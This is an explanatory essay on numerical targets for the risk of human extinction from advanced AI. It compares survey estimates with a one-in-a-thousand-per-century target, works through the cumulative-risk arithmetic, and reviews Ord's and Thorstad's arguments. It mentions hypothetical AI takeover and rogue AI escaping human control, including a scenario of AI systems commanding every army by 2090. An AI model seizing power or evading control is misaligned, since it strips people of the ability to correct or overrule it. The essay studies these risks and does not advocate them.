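# Numerical extinction-risk targets for advanced AI: how low a risk per century would count as success

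## What a numerical extinction-risk target has to specify

A numerical extinction-risk target is a probability of human extinction, over a stated period, that people working on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) aim to get below. They worry that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control or help someone build a weapon that kills everyone. Researchers who share this worry often estimate how likely such an outcome is, and call the estimate their "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. A target is instead the level the risk would have to fall below for the work to count as a success.

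A typical wording would be "less than a one in a thousand chance of human extinction from AI per century". The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* uses a similar figure as a bound on natural extinction risk, not as a goal for AI. Two people could accept this target and still disagree about whether the world had met it. They might have different events in mind, count different causes as "AI", start the century in different years, trust different people's probabilities, or want different degrees of confidence.

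### Extinction, existential catastrophe and takeover

Forecasters need a cut-off for extinction. The organisers of a large forecasting tournament in 2022 set theirs at a world population below 5,000.

It is harder to decide whether extinction is the right event for a target. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds two faults in the simplest definition of existential catastrophe, the extinction of the human species. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction can be the catastrophe. The disappearance of *Homo sapiens* also need not be a disaster if successors, evolved or built, have the same intelligence and capacity for well-being. She therefore revises the definition to the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Even this omits outcomes that would be about as bad although people survive, such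 as a nuclear war that leaves a small population at subsistence level for good, or a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Writers on the subject therefore commonly use "existential catastrophe" in a wider sense that covers extinction and any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

AI takeover is an alternative to both. It means that decisive power over what happens in the world passes from people to AI systems. A takeover could end in extinction or stop well short of it.

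Suppose that by 2090 AI systems run the economy and command every army. Eight billion people live in reasonable comfort, but none of them can ever again carry out a decision that the systems oppose. This outcome would meet a target for extinction risk but fail one for takeover risk. Whether it counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how good those lives are and how far the systems' decisions still reflect what people value, and reasonable people will disagree about that.

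Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that an AI takeover would lead to literal human extinction about a quarter of the time. On that guess, a 0.4% risk of takeover per century would carry a 0.1% risk of extinction, which is right at the limit in the sample target, even though the risk of takeover would be four times that limit. Greenblatt's estimate also counts extinctions up to 300 years after a takeover. Some of those extinctions would fall outside the century in which people lost control, so a target has to specify whether it dates a catastrophe by the loss of control or by the deaths.

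Public warnings about AI mix extinction with other outcomes, such as loss of control. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Christiano added that most people could die if that happened, which would still not be extinction. In 2023 he estimated about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of an AI takeover.

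The wider event is hard to confirm in practice. Greaves points out that an observer just after a seemingly permanent takeover could not know it was permanent. If the definition depends on how much value the future actually loses, nobody could be certain for a very long time whether the catastrophe had occurred.

### Causes and dates

A target also has to specify which causes count as "from AI". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used a list of four. Malicious use includes terrorists designing a pathogen with AI help. In an AI race, armies or companies under competitive pressure deploy unsafe systems or cede control to them. Organisational failures include accidents, leaks and thefts at the firms that build AI. Rogue AI means systems that people cannot control. Kauk asked 241 large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots,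 to name the most likely cause, and 88% of their answers were rogue AI. A target that covered only rogue AI would be easier to meet, but it would leave out the risk of someone using a perfectly obedient system to cause a plague.

A target can also define AI risk too broadly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a report on forecasts from May and June 2026, some participants argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others considered the non-AI routes substantial risks. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused directly by AI by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause. If AI's involvement were enough to make a catastrophe count as AI risk, the first group's view would put most of the difference between those figures under AI risk, even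 though the overall danger would be the same.

"Per century" could mean the hundred years from today, the 74 or so left until 2100, or every century from now on. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and gave different random groups different versions of one question. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, all the versions asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One had no time limit, one added "within the next 100 years", and one named human inability to control AI as the cause. The mean answer was 16.2% without a time limit and 14.4% with the hundred-year limit; the median was 5% for both. Most respondents seem to have expected that any such catastrophe would happen within 100 years.

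Individual researchers seldom give estimates for the same period. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the odds of human extinction within the next decade were over 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two other figures, about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no period stated, and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Converting such figures to a common period requires assumptions about how risk accumulates. Even without those assumptions, the risk over a century is at least the risk over its first decade, so anyone who accepts Hubinger's number must put the century's risk at more than a hundred times the sample target. Williams's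 condition also raises the choice of whether a target applies to the world on its current course or to one in which governments have already reacted.

### Whose probability, and how sure

A figure for the probability of human extinction from AI is a degree of belief, a measure of how strongly someone expects the event given what they know. A person who puts it at 25% expects extinction as strongly as they would expect to draw the only red ball from a bag of four. The other common meaning of probability is an observed frequency, such as an airline's accident rate, where anyone with the records can divide accidents by flights and get the same answer. Human extinction has no such record because it has never happened and could happen only once.

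Degrees of belief belong to somebody, and they cannot be read off the world as a frequency can. What observers can check is a person's record on other questions. If events to which a forecaster gives 10% happen about a tenth of the time, that is some reason to listen to the same forecaster on matters that nobody can check. Here the record does little to settle whom to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared domain experts with superforecasters, people with proven records in forecasting, on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well overall. Their long-run forecasts for AI were far apart. (Some critics doubt that numbers for so remote an event mean anything, which matters most when someone has to verify that a target has been met.)

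A target must therefore say whether the judge is the developer, a regulator, or a panel with a rule for combining its members' answers. The rule matters because the mean and the median can differ widely. Among the AI researchers who answered the question without a time limit, the mean was more than three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk found much closer agreement among language models, whose middle 90% ran from 3.5% to 15.8% around a median of 10%. That agreement would be a poor reason to appoint them as judges, since Kauk thinks their answers probably reflect what people have written, including published expert polls.

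The form of the question can affect the estimate even more than the choice of judge. AI Impacts mentions an experiment in which people first saw examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. AI Impacts regards this as a single surprising result that nobody has yet repeated, but a target written as "one in a thousand" encourages people to answer in that form.

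A target also has to specify whether the overall risk must be below the limit or whether the assessor must only be confident that it is. The sample wording fits either standard. An assessor might be 90% sure that a system's design is sound, and put the risk of extinction at 1 in 10,000 if it is and 5% if it isn't. The assessor could then truthfully report 90% confidence that the risk is below one in a thousand. But the overall probability of extinction would be 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.5%, which is five times the target. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the assessor is wrong about the design. To bring the total under 0.1%, the assessor would need to be more than 98% sure that the design is sound.

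### Estimates, targets and thresholds

An estimate is a judgment of how large the risk is now. A target is the level an effort aims to get below, and a threshold is a limit above which an activity may not go ahead. The same number could be used as either a target or a threshold. If the best estimate is 25%, a target of 0.1% means there is a great deal of work to do, while a threshold of 0.1% means work on advanced AI has to stop today. Someone could also hold both at different levels, such as a threshold of 1% for continuing at all and a target of 0.1% for the long run.

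Much of the public argument in 2026 did not separate estimates of risk from thresholds for acceptable risk. Axios observed that inside a laboratory a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety giving one-in-ten odds of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft. Researchers offer an estimate, and the public compares it with a threshold it already applies to aeroplanes. Many researchers now seem to make a similar comparison. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

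### Where estimates stand in 2026

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in existential-risk work, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and none was below 5%.

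Going from 25% to the sample target of 0.1% means cutting the risk by a factor of 250, or 340 if we start from the mean estimate. Even the most optimistic respondent's estimate was fifty times the target.

These people were at the meeting because they already took the danger seriously. One critic complained that the organisers had invited a narrow intellectual circle and circulated memos that would influence the answers. The organisers accepted much of the first point but thought the second was overstated. This sort of selection can change an estimate substantially. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience that had chosen to attend a talk on the subject. Before the talk, their average answer to a question adapted from the AI researchers' survey was 50.5%.

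Surveys of AI researchers in general give lower figures, though their results conflict on how worried the field is. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers and concludes that they are not concerned. AI Impacts, which ran the Grace survey, puts the response rate of the University College London survey at 4% and its own at 15%. That favours the AI Impacts figures, but AI Impacts has a stake in the comparison.

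Set beside the sample target, the main figures look like this:

| Who answered | Event | Period | Figure | Multiple of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | By 2100 | 25% | 250 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, from AI | No limit | 5% | 50 |
| AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid | 20 to 100 |
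| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 2.13% | 21 |

None of the rows measures the event in the sample target. The Summit question did not mention AI, and one attendee had mainly nuclear war in mind. Another put extinction itself below 10% and considered disempowerment the greater danger, though it might not make the future bad. AI Impacts says nobody knows how much of the researchers' 5% is literal extinction, and sees some evidence that the share is low. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is much less severe than extinction, so the multiples of 20 to 100 overstate the distance to an extinction target. The factor of 250 probably overstates it too.

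A smaller study shows how the definition of the event can change one group's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 forecasters and experts worked through their disagreements about AI. The concerned participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, which would mean the world has already nearly met a one-in-a-thousand target. The organisers defined the catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world output under $1 trillion a year or a population under one million. One critic objected that a typical AI takeover would not count, because it would bring a booming economy and leave some people alive. When the organisers asked instead for the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within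 a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics' median was 1%, ten times the target.

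## How risk per century adds up over time

Most of the estimates above stop at 2100. A small risk per century can add up to a near certainty over enough later centuries. How fast that happens depends on whether the risk stays constant, falls, or comes mostly in one burst.

### Constant risk

Let p be the chance of extinction in a century, given that people are alive at its start. The chance of surviving that century is 1 − p. If p never changes, the chance of surviving two centuries is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − p)^n. The average time until extinction is 1/p centuries, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six.

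At the sample target of 0.1% per century, the average survival time is 1,000 centuries, or 100,000 years. The chance of lasting that long is only about 37%, because a few very long survival times pull the average up. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that humanity would have about a million years left if it lasted as long as a typical species. If the risk stayed at 0.1% in every century, the chance of surviving those 10,000 centuries would be 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

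The risk per century, p, is a hazard rate, meaning the chance of catastrophe in a century given survival up to then. To convert it to a yearly rate a, we solve (1 − a)^100 = 1 − p. A risk of 0.1% per century is almost exactly 0.001% per year, or 1 in 100,000. Dividing p by 100 is accurate only when the risk is small. A 50% risk per century is 0.69% per year, not 0.5%, because each year's risk applies only if the world has survived until then.

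Annual and per-century risks are easy to confuse. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, put the chance of extinction at 0.1% per year, which is about 9.5% per century, nearly a hundred times the sample target. *Extinction risk and longtermism* calculates that if this annual risk never changed, there would be a 99.3% chance of extinction within 5,000 years and less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. Its author considers these long-run figures much too pessimistic because they assume a fixed rate.

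### Falling risk and existential security

In *The Precipice*, Ord applies the same arithmetic to existential catastrophe and argues that a low risk is not enough. If the risk fell to 1% per century and stayed there, humanity would last another 10,000 years on average. Ord calls this an excellent start, but it is only about 5% of the time humanity has already survived.

He then supposes that each century's risk is a tenth lower than the one before: 1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on. The chance of surviving every century is

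(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90.46%.

If the risk starts at 1% per century and falls by a tenth each century, the risks over infinitely many centuries add up to only 1% ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10%. The total chance of catastrophe can never exceed this sum, so the chance of surviving forever is at least 90%. If the risk starts at 0.1% instead, the sum is 1% and the chance of surviving forever is about 99%.

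| Risk per century | Survive 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 100,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| Constant 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.0045% |
| 1%, falling by a tenth each century | 93.7% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 0.1%, falling by a tenth each century | 99.4% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Over the first thousand years, total risk is about the same whether a 0.1% risk per century falls or stays constant, so someone who cares mainly about the next few generations can ignore the difference. It matters far more to someone who cares about the next million years, because it largely determines the chance that humanity survives that long.

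The total risk depends on how fast the risk per century falls as well as where it starts. A risk that starts at 0.1% and falls by a hundredth of its value each century adds up to 10%, the same as Ord's series starting from 1%. If the risk falls too slowly, the sum has no limit and extinction is eventually certain. This would happen if the risk were 0.1% in the first century, half of 0.1% in the second, a third of 0.1% in the third, and so on. Even then, the chance of surviving a billion years is about 98%.

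A constant risk can also be good enough if it is extremely low and the future has an end. Earth will probably become hard to live on in roughly a billion years, or ten million centuries. A constant risk of one in a billion per century would add up to about 1% over that time. This is a million times stricter than the sample target, but it doesn't require the risk to keep falling from one century to the next.

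Ord wants humanity to reach existential security, his term for a condition where risk is "low and stays low". He proposes that humanity treat its total risk as a budget for its entire future, to be spent very sparingly because nobody can replenish it. A century at 1% risk would use a tenth of a 10% lifetime budget. A century at 25%, the median at the February 2026 summit, would exceed the whole budget. At a constant 0.1% per century, it would take about 29,000 years to accumulate the same 25% risk.

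Later generations would have to keep to the budget too. Ord thinks this may be easier than it sounds, because institutions and knowledge built now can lower risk in many later centuries without extra effort, and there may be a limited number of dangerous technologies to invent. He has also suggested a constitution for humanity that would bind each generation to a smaller share of the budget than the one before.

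In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) is much less hopeful about this kind of cooperation. Each generation would make all the sacrifices that its caution required but bear only a tiny part of the loss from a catastrophe. People are impatient, their altruism is limited, and no generation can punish a later one for breaking the agreement. A few careless generations could also raise the average risk so much that it would take an enormous time to bring it back down. If the present generation runs a one-in-ten risk and the aim is an average of one in a million, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk.

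### Danger concentrated in a few years

A risk of 0.1% per century averages 1 in 100,000 per year. If all of it fell in the 2030s, the risk would be about 1 in 10,000 in each of those ten years and zero in the other ninety. The total for the century would be the same, so this pattern and an even spread would both meet a limit of 0.1% per century, but only the even spread would meet a yearly limit of 1 in 100,000.

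Averages over longer periods can hide far more risk. Suppose that the arrival of superhuman AI carries a 5% risk of extinction within one decade, and that there is no risk in the rest of the next 5,000 years. The average over those fifty centuries is 0.1% per century. If the target were read as a long-run average, the world would meet it even though people alive today faced fifty times the limit. A target has to apply to each century separately to prevent this.

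Converting a forecast into a risk per century also requires a view on whether the danger from AI will pass. Hubinger's estimate was over 10% within the next decade. A 10% risk that recurred every decade would add up to 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, over a century, but the total would stay at 10% if all the danger lay in the first decade. The summit's 25% by 2100 becomes 32% for a full century at a constant rate, but stays at 25% if the danger is over by 2100.

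### State risks and transition risks

Writers usually approach that question by distinguishing state risks from transition risks. According to the reference entry *State vs. step risk*, the distinction seems to come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A state risk lasts as long as some condition does, and it grows with the time people spend in that condition. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because it has another year to arrive. A transition risk (or step risk) comes from passing from one condition to another, and its size generally doesn't depend on how long the passage takes.

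Every year of exposure to a state risk adds to the total risk, which is a reason to deal with state risks early. This reason does not apply to transition risks, where delay may give people time to prepare or may make things worse.

The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk. It also argues that most of the danger to humanity comes from transitions, because man-made risks tend to be transition risks and are much larger than natural ones. That conclusion seems hasty, since nuclear weapons are man-made but the danger of nuclear war has lasted as long as the arsenals have.

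AI probably poses both a one-time risk and a continuing one. If the first systems that could overpower humanity don't try to, much of the danger may be over. But if anyone with a capable system can design a pathogen, that danger lasts as long as such systems exist. *Extinction risk and longtermism* treats superintelligent AI mainly as a transition risk, but concedes that some risk might persist afterwards unless a benign system gained a permanent advantage over all its competitors.

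If the transition carries an extinction risk t and each century after it carries a lasting risk s, the chance of surviving the transition and the next n centuries is (1 − t) × (1 − s)^n. With t at 0.1% and s at 0.001%, the chance of surviving a million years is about 90%. Nearly all of the roughly 10% chance of extinction comes from the lasting risk, even though s is only a hundredth of t.

A limit per century suits the lasting risk, but delay alone can keep the risk from the transition within it. Suppose the arrival of superhuman AI carries a 10% risk of extinction whenever it happens, and a strict treaty leaves only a 0.5% chance that it happens this century. The risk for the century is then 0.05%, well within the sample target, even though the arrival itself is no safer. The treaty might still be a very good idea if people use the time to reduce the 10% risk.

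Uncertainty about timing can also make a one-time risk look permanent. If the same transition, with its 10% risk of extinction, is equally likely to occur in any of the next five centuries, a forecaster should assign a risk of about 2% to each century. Someone who saw only the 2% figure might think the risk continues at that rate forever.

A limit per transition avoids both problems, but somebody has to decide when the transition begins and ends. If superhuman AI arrives through twenty generations of systems, each with a separate 0.1% risk, the total is about 2%. A limit on the transition alone also doesn't cover the risk afterwards. For AI, it is probably better to set two limits, one on the total risk over the whole transition, however many systems and years it takes, and a much lower one on the risk in each century after that.

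### Thorstad on cumulative risk

The difference between risk per century and cumulative risk also matters to an argument about how much reducing extinction risk is worth. Longtermists, who put great moral weight on the far future, often say that even tiny reductions are worth an enormous amount. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years, or about 10^16 lives in total. He concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives, since 10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8.

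Thorstad calls this misleading, though not strictly false. The calculation works only if the reduction applies to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years, because only then does it buy a 10^−8 chance of all those lives. Humanity must therefore end up with at least a 10^−8 chance of surviving ten million centuries. At a constant risk r per century, that means

(1 − r)^10,000,000 ≥ 10^−8.

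Thorstad concludes that r must be about 1.6 in a million. The correct solution is about 1.84 in a million, and his figure would give a survival chance roughly ten times higher than the one he asks for. This error doesn't undermine his argument, because many longtermists put the risk this century at 15% to 20%, and either figure requires reducing that risk by a factor of around 100,000. Even the sample target of 0.1% is more than 500 times too high. On these assumptions, the change Bostrom presents as minute is huge, and nearly all of it has to happen in centuries that people today can hardly influence.

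Thorstad's companion paper, *High risk, low reward*, examines the value of reducing risk in the present century alone. In its simplest model, every century of human life has the same value v and the same risk r, so the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. This equals 4v when the risk is 20% per century and 999v when it is 0.1%.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries' risk unchanged. Whatever the level of risk, the gain is f × v, where v is the value of one century. Even removing this century's risk entirely would be worth only one extra century, because the next century would be just as dangerous as before. This goes against the common view that safety work is more valuable when the risk is higher.

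The way out is to suppose that the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. He works out the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, for different lengths of the dangerous period and different risks afterwards. The values are in centuries of human life:

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
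|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(The paper's text gives 160 for two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, but its formula and table both give 16.) The value is large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend to someone with the same chance on each day of a year. The first person should do almost anything to survive until Monday. The second is very unlikely to survive the year, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

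### A dangerous stage followed by a safe one

Thorstad's critics mostly accept the formulas but reject the assumption that risk is constant. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that we should look at whether there is a reasonable chance of reaching a state where the risk is close to zero, rather than at the average risk per century.

Suppose this century's risk is 25%, and whoever survives it has a 10% chance of being safe for good. Humanity then has at least a 7.5% chance of a very long future. Cutting this century's risk to 0.1% would raise that to about 10%. This gain of 2.5 percentage points is about 2.5 million times the reduction Bostrom considered, and it doesn't require anyone alive today to control what happens in the year 1,000,000. On this view, humanity could lose nearly everything by missing an AI target in the next few decades, even if most possible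 futures are doomed for other reasons.

Uncertainty about the rate also helps the critics. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the Stern figure is at least ten times too high. Suppose we consider 0.1% and 0.01% per year equally likely. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is almost zero at the higher rate and 37% at the lower one, so our overall chance is about 18%. A constant rate of 0.017% per year would give the same result, and that is much closer to the lower rate than to the midpoint of the two. Over long periods, the lower rate accounts for almost all of the overall chance of survival, because survival at the higher rate is so unlikely.

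It is harder to settle whether there is a safe stage to reach. Thorstad objects that people who think the risk is high now usually blame powerful new technology, and later technology will be more powerful still. He finds the hope that humanity will grow wiser short on detail. He takes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In it, people who are already rich gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they move labour and research into safety until the risk falls towards zero. But Thorstad points out that most of the feared risks come from technology, not consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. A system for deflecting asteroids could also steer them towards Earth. And countries may spend far less on safety than the model's ideal society would, since each would prefer to leave the cost to others.

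*High risk, low reward* leaves out one argument, that AI itself could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. Thorstad says the topic is too large for the paper, but his critics rely heavily on it. *Extinction risk and longtermism* gives a 5% or 10% chance that something, perhaps a benign superintelligence or the settlement of space, will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why the figure was 5% rather than 0.5% or 50%, the author replied that it was a subjective judgment. I find it hard to see what else it could be, and a figure of one in a million would need at least as much justification.

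## Where one in a thousand comes from: Toby Ord and the natural extinction rate

The figure of one in a thousand per century comes from an argument about asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, and would probably have died out long ago if the risk from these hazards were high. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast episode about his book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord says it is easy to show from this record that natural risks "should be lower than about 1 in 1000 per century". The abstract of his 2015 talk *Will we cause our own extinction?* had already put natural risk below 1% per century and "probably less than 0.1%".

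### The argument from survival

Ord's argument reverses the calculation in the previous section. Humanity has survived 2,000 centuries, so which risks per century make that believable?

| Natural risk per century | Chance of surviving 2,000 centuries |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2 in a billion |
| 0.34% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 13.5% |
| 0.05% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 82% |

According to *Summary of The Precipice (1 of 4)*, the book puts natural extinction risk almost certainly below 0.34% per century, with a best guess of at most 0.05%. At 0.05%, or one in 2,000, humanity would survive for an average of 2,000 centuries, which is how long it has lasted so far. Ord gave the same one in 2,000 figure in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

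The record almost rules out a natural extinction risk of 1% per century. It is much weaker evidence against a risk of 0.1%, because humanity would still have had a 13.5% chance of surviving this long at that rate.

If natural extinction risk were exactly 0.1% per century, humanity would have had a 13.5% chance of surviving this long. That is different from the probability that the risk is at least 0.1%, which also depends on what someone believed about the risk before looking at the record. Someone who began by thinking all rates equally likely would end up giving a 13.5% probability to rates above 0.1%. Someone who began by thinking every order of magnitude between one in a million and one in a hundred equally likely would give those rates less than 1%. Both could say that natural risk is probably below 0.1%, but with very different confidence.

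### How firm the bound is

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) work out the argument in detail in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They use how long humanity has survived instead of adding up the known hazards, because a list could miss unknown ones.

They assume a constant extinction rate μ per year, which fits the fossil record of many groups of species fairly well. The chance of surviving t years is then e^(−μt). To get the relative likelihood of each rate, they divide this chance by the chance at a rate of 1 in 100 million per year, where survival is almost certain. They say with "modest confidence" that the true rate is below the rate with a relative likelihood of 10%, and with "near certainty" that it is below the rate with a relative likelihood of one in a million.

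The result depends on when humanity's record begins. Converted from years to centuries, their upper bounds are:

| Start of the record | Length in years | 10% likelihood | 1% likelihood | One-in-a-million likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 430 | 1 in 140 |
| Older fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 680 | 1 in 230 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 430 |
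| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 1,400 |

One in a thousand is close to the top left figure, which combines the shortest record with the weakest standard of confidence. If we require near certainty, the same record shows only that natural risk is below 1 in 140. A near-certain bound below one in a thousand requires counting the whole genus and assuming that its earlier species faced dangers like ours.

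If the rate has varied, the bounds apply to its average over the period. They hold today only for dangers that have not grown. Ord thinks natural dangers have shrunk, since humans spent about 130,000 of the last 200,000 years on one continent and now live in many more places, with many more crops and technologies.

Another worry is that the record may understate the risk, because only survivors can look back at it. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, imagined thousands of inhabited planets, with natural disasters wiping out the people on most of them. The survivors on the other planets would all conclude that the risk was low. Ord replied that if the risk were 50% per century, a species that evolved ten centuries sooner would be about a thousand times more likely to survive, so nearly all observers should find themselves living about as early as observers could exist.

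Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put this reasoning into four models. In each, a species has to pass a further step, such as language or science, before it can study its own past. In the simplest model, the step has a constant chance of happening each year. The bias disappears if the step usually comes quickly and is greatest if it usually takes far longer than 200,000 years, but even then the 10% bound only loosens from 1 in 870 to about 1 in 500 per century. The bias is limited because, in a very deadly world, the few species that reached the step would have reached it early. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years and the step after a million, those species would take about 1,000 years on average to reach it, so their past would be far shorter than ours.

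The bias still matters for the one-in-a-thousand figure. In that worst case, the model's formula raises the relative likelihood of a 0.1% risk from 13.5% to 41%, which is too high to be much evidence against a risk of that size.

The bias could be much larger if science could only appear after a fixed time of almost 200,000 years, because every observer would then see a long record however dangerous nature was. Two of the other models approach this result if they make early observers unlikely enough. The paper rejects such assumptions as overconfident. For the bias to account for our long record at a natural risk of 1% per century, we would have to think that an early start on science was even less likely than surviving 2,000 such centuries, which had a chance of about 2 in a billion. (The paper says 1 in 200 million, apparently a slip.) The archaeology also suggests that the timing could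 have varied. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

The extinction rates of other species provide a check that doesn't depend on human survival. The highest estimate the paper cites for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 5,600 per century. With a correction for gaps in the fossil record, the median hominin species lasted about 970,000 years, which implies a risk of roughly 1 in 9,700 per century. Most supervolcanic eruptions probably don't threaten extinction, so the bound can hold even if they occur every 17,000 years, as one recent estimate suggests. Human communities in South Africa thrived before and after the huge Toba eruption 74,000 years ago.

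None of this puts an upper limit on the risk from AI, or from anything else people have invented recently. The paper gives nuclear war as an example. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Even if only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times the paper's most cautious bound for natural causes.

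### Ord's estimates for the next hundred years

For man-made dangers, Ord relies on judgment. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, says that his numbers can't be precise, but that phrases like "a grave risk" could mean anything from 1% to 99%. These are his main estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years:

| Source of risk | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
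| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| All natural risks above, and others like them | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Total, including risks not listed here | 1 in 6 |

Ord estimates the risks from nuclear war and climate change at one in a thousand each, and he wants the world to reduce both. His estimate for AI is a hundred times higher. Nearly all of the natural risk comes from supervolcanoes. Ord puts the chance of a supervolcanic eruption in a century at 1 in 200, so he must think that about one in fifty of these eruptions would be an existential catastrophe.

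These estimates cover more than extinction. A comment in the online discussion *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI* notes that the one in ten for AI includes futures in which people survive, so his figure for extinction must be lower. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that Ord mostly discusses an AI system seizing control but also mentions builders who want to win wars or maximise profits, so it is unclear what "unaligned AI" includes. Ord also dates a catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential. For an asteroid, that would be the last day on which people could still have prevented the impact, even if it came much later.

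The total of one in six allows for people responding to the danger. Ord told 80,000 Hours that if the world carried on mostly ignoring these risks, he would put the total at about one in three.

In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord reviewed the largest risks without changing any of his numbers. He had rounded most of them to the nearest factor of ten, and none had moved that far. He found that climate risk had fallen, because emissions were heading for the lower middle of the projected range and scientists had narrowed their estimates of how strongly the climate responds. Nuclear risk had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and a new arms race was likely. He found no clear direction for pandemics or AI. Two facts about language models were reassuring: they had learned a great deal about human values from text, and they were not inherently agents, meaning systems that pursue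 goals by acting in the world. But some of the world's largest companies had begun to race each other on AI. Developers have since turned language models into agents on a large scale, so the fact that they are not inherently agents is now much less reassuring.

### Fodor's criticism

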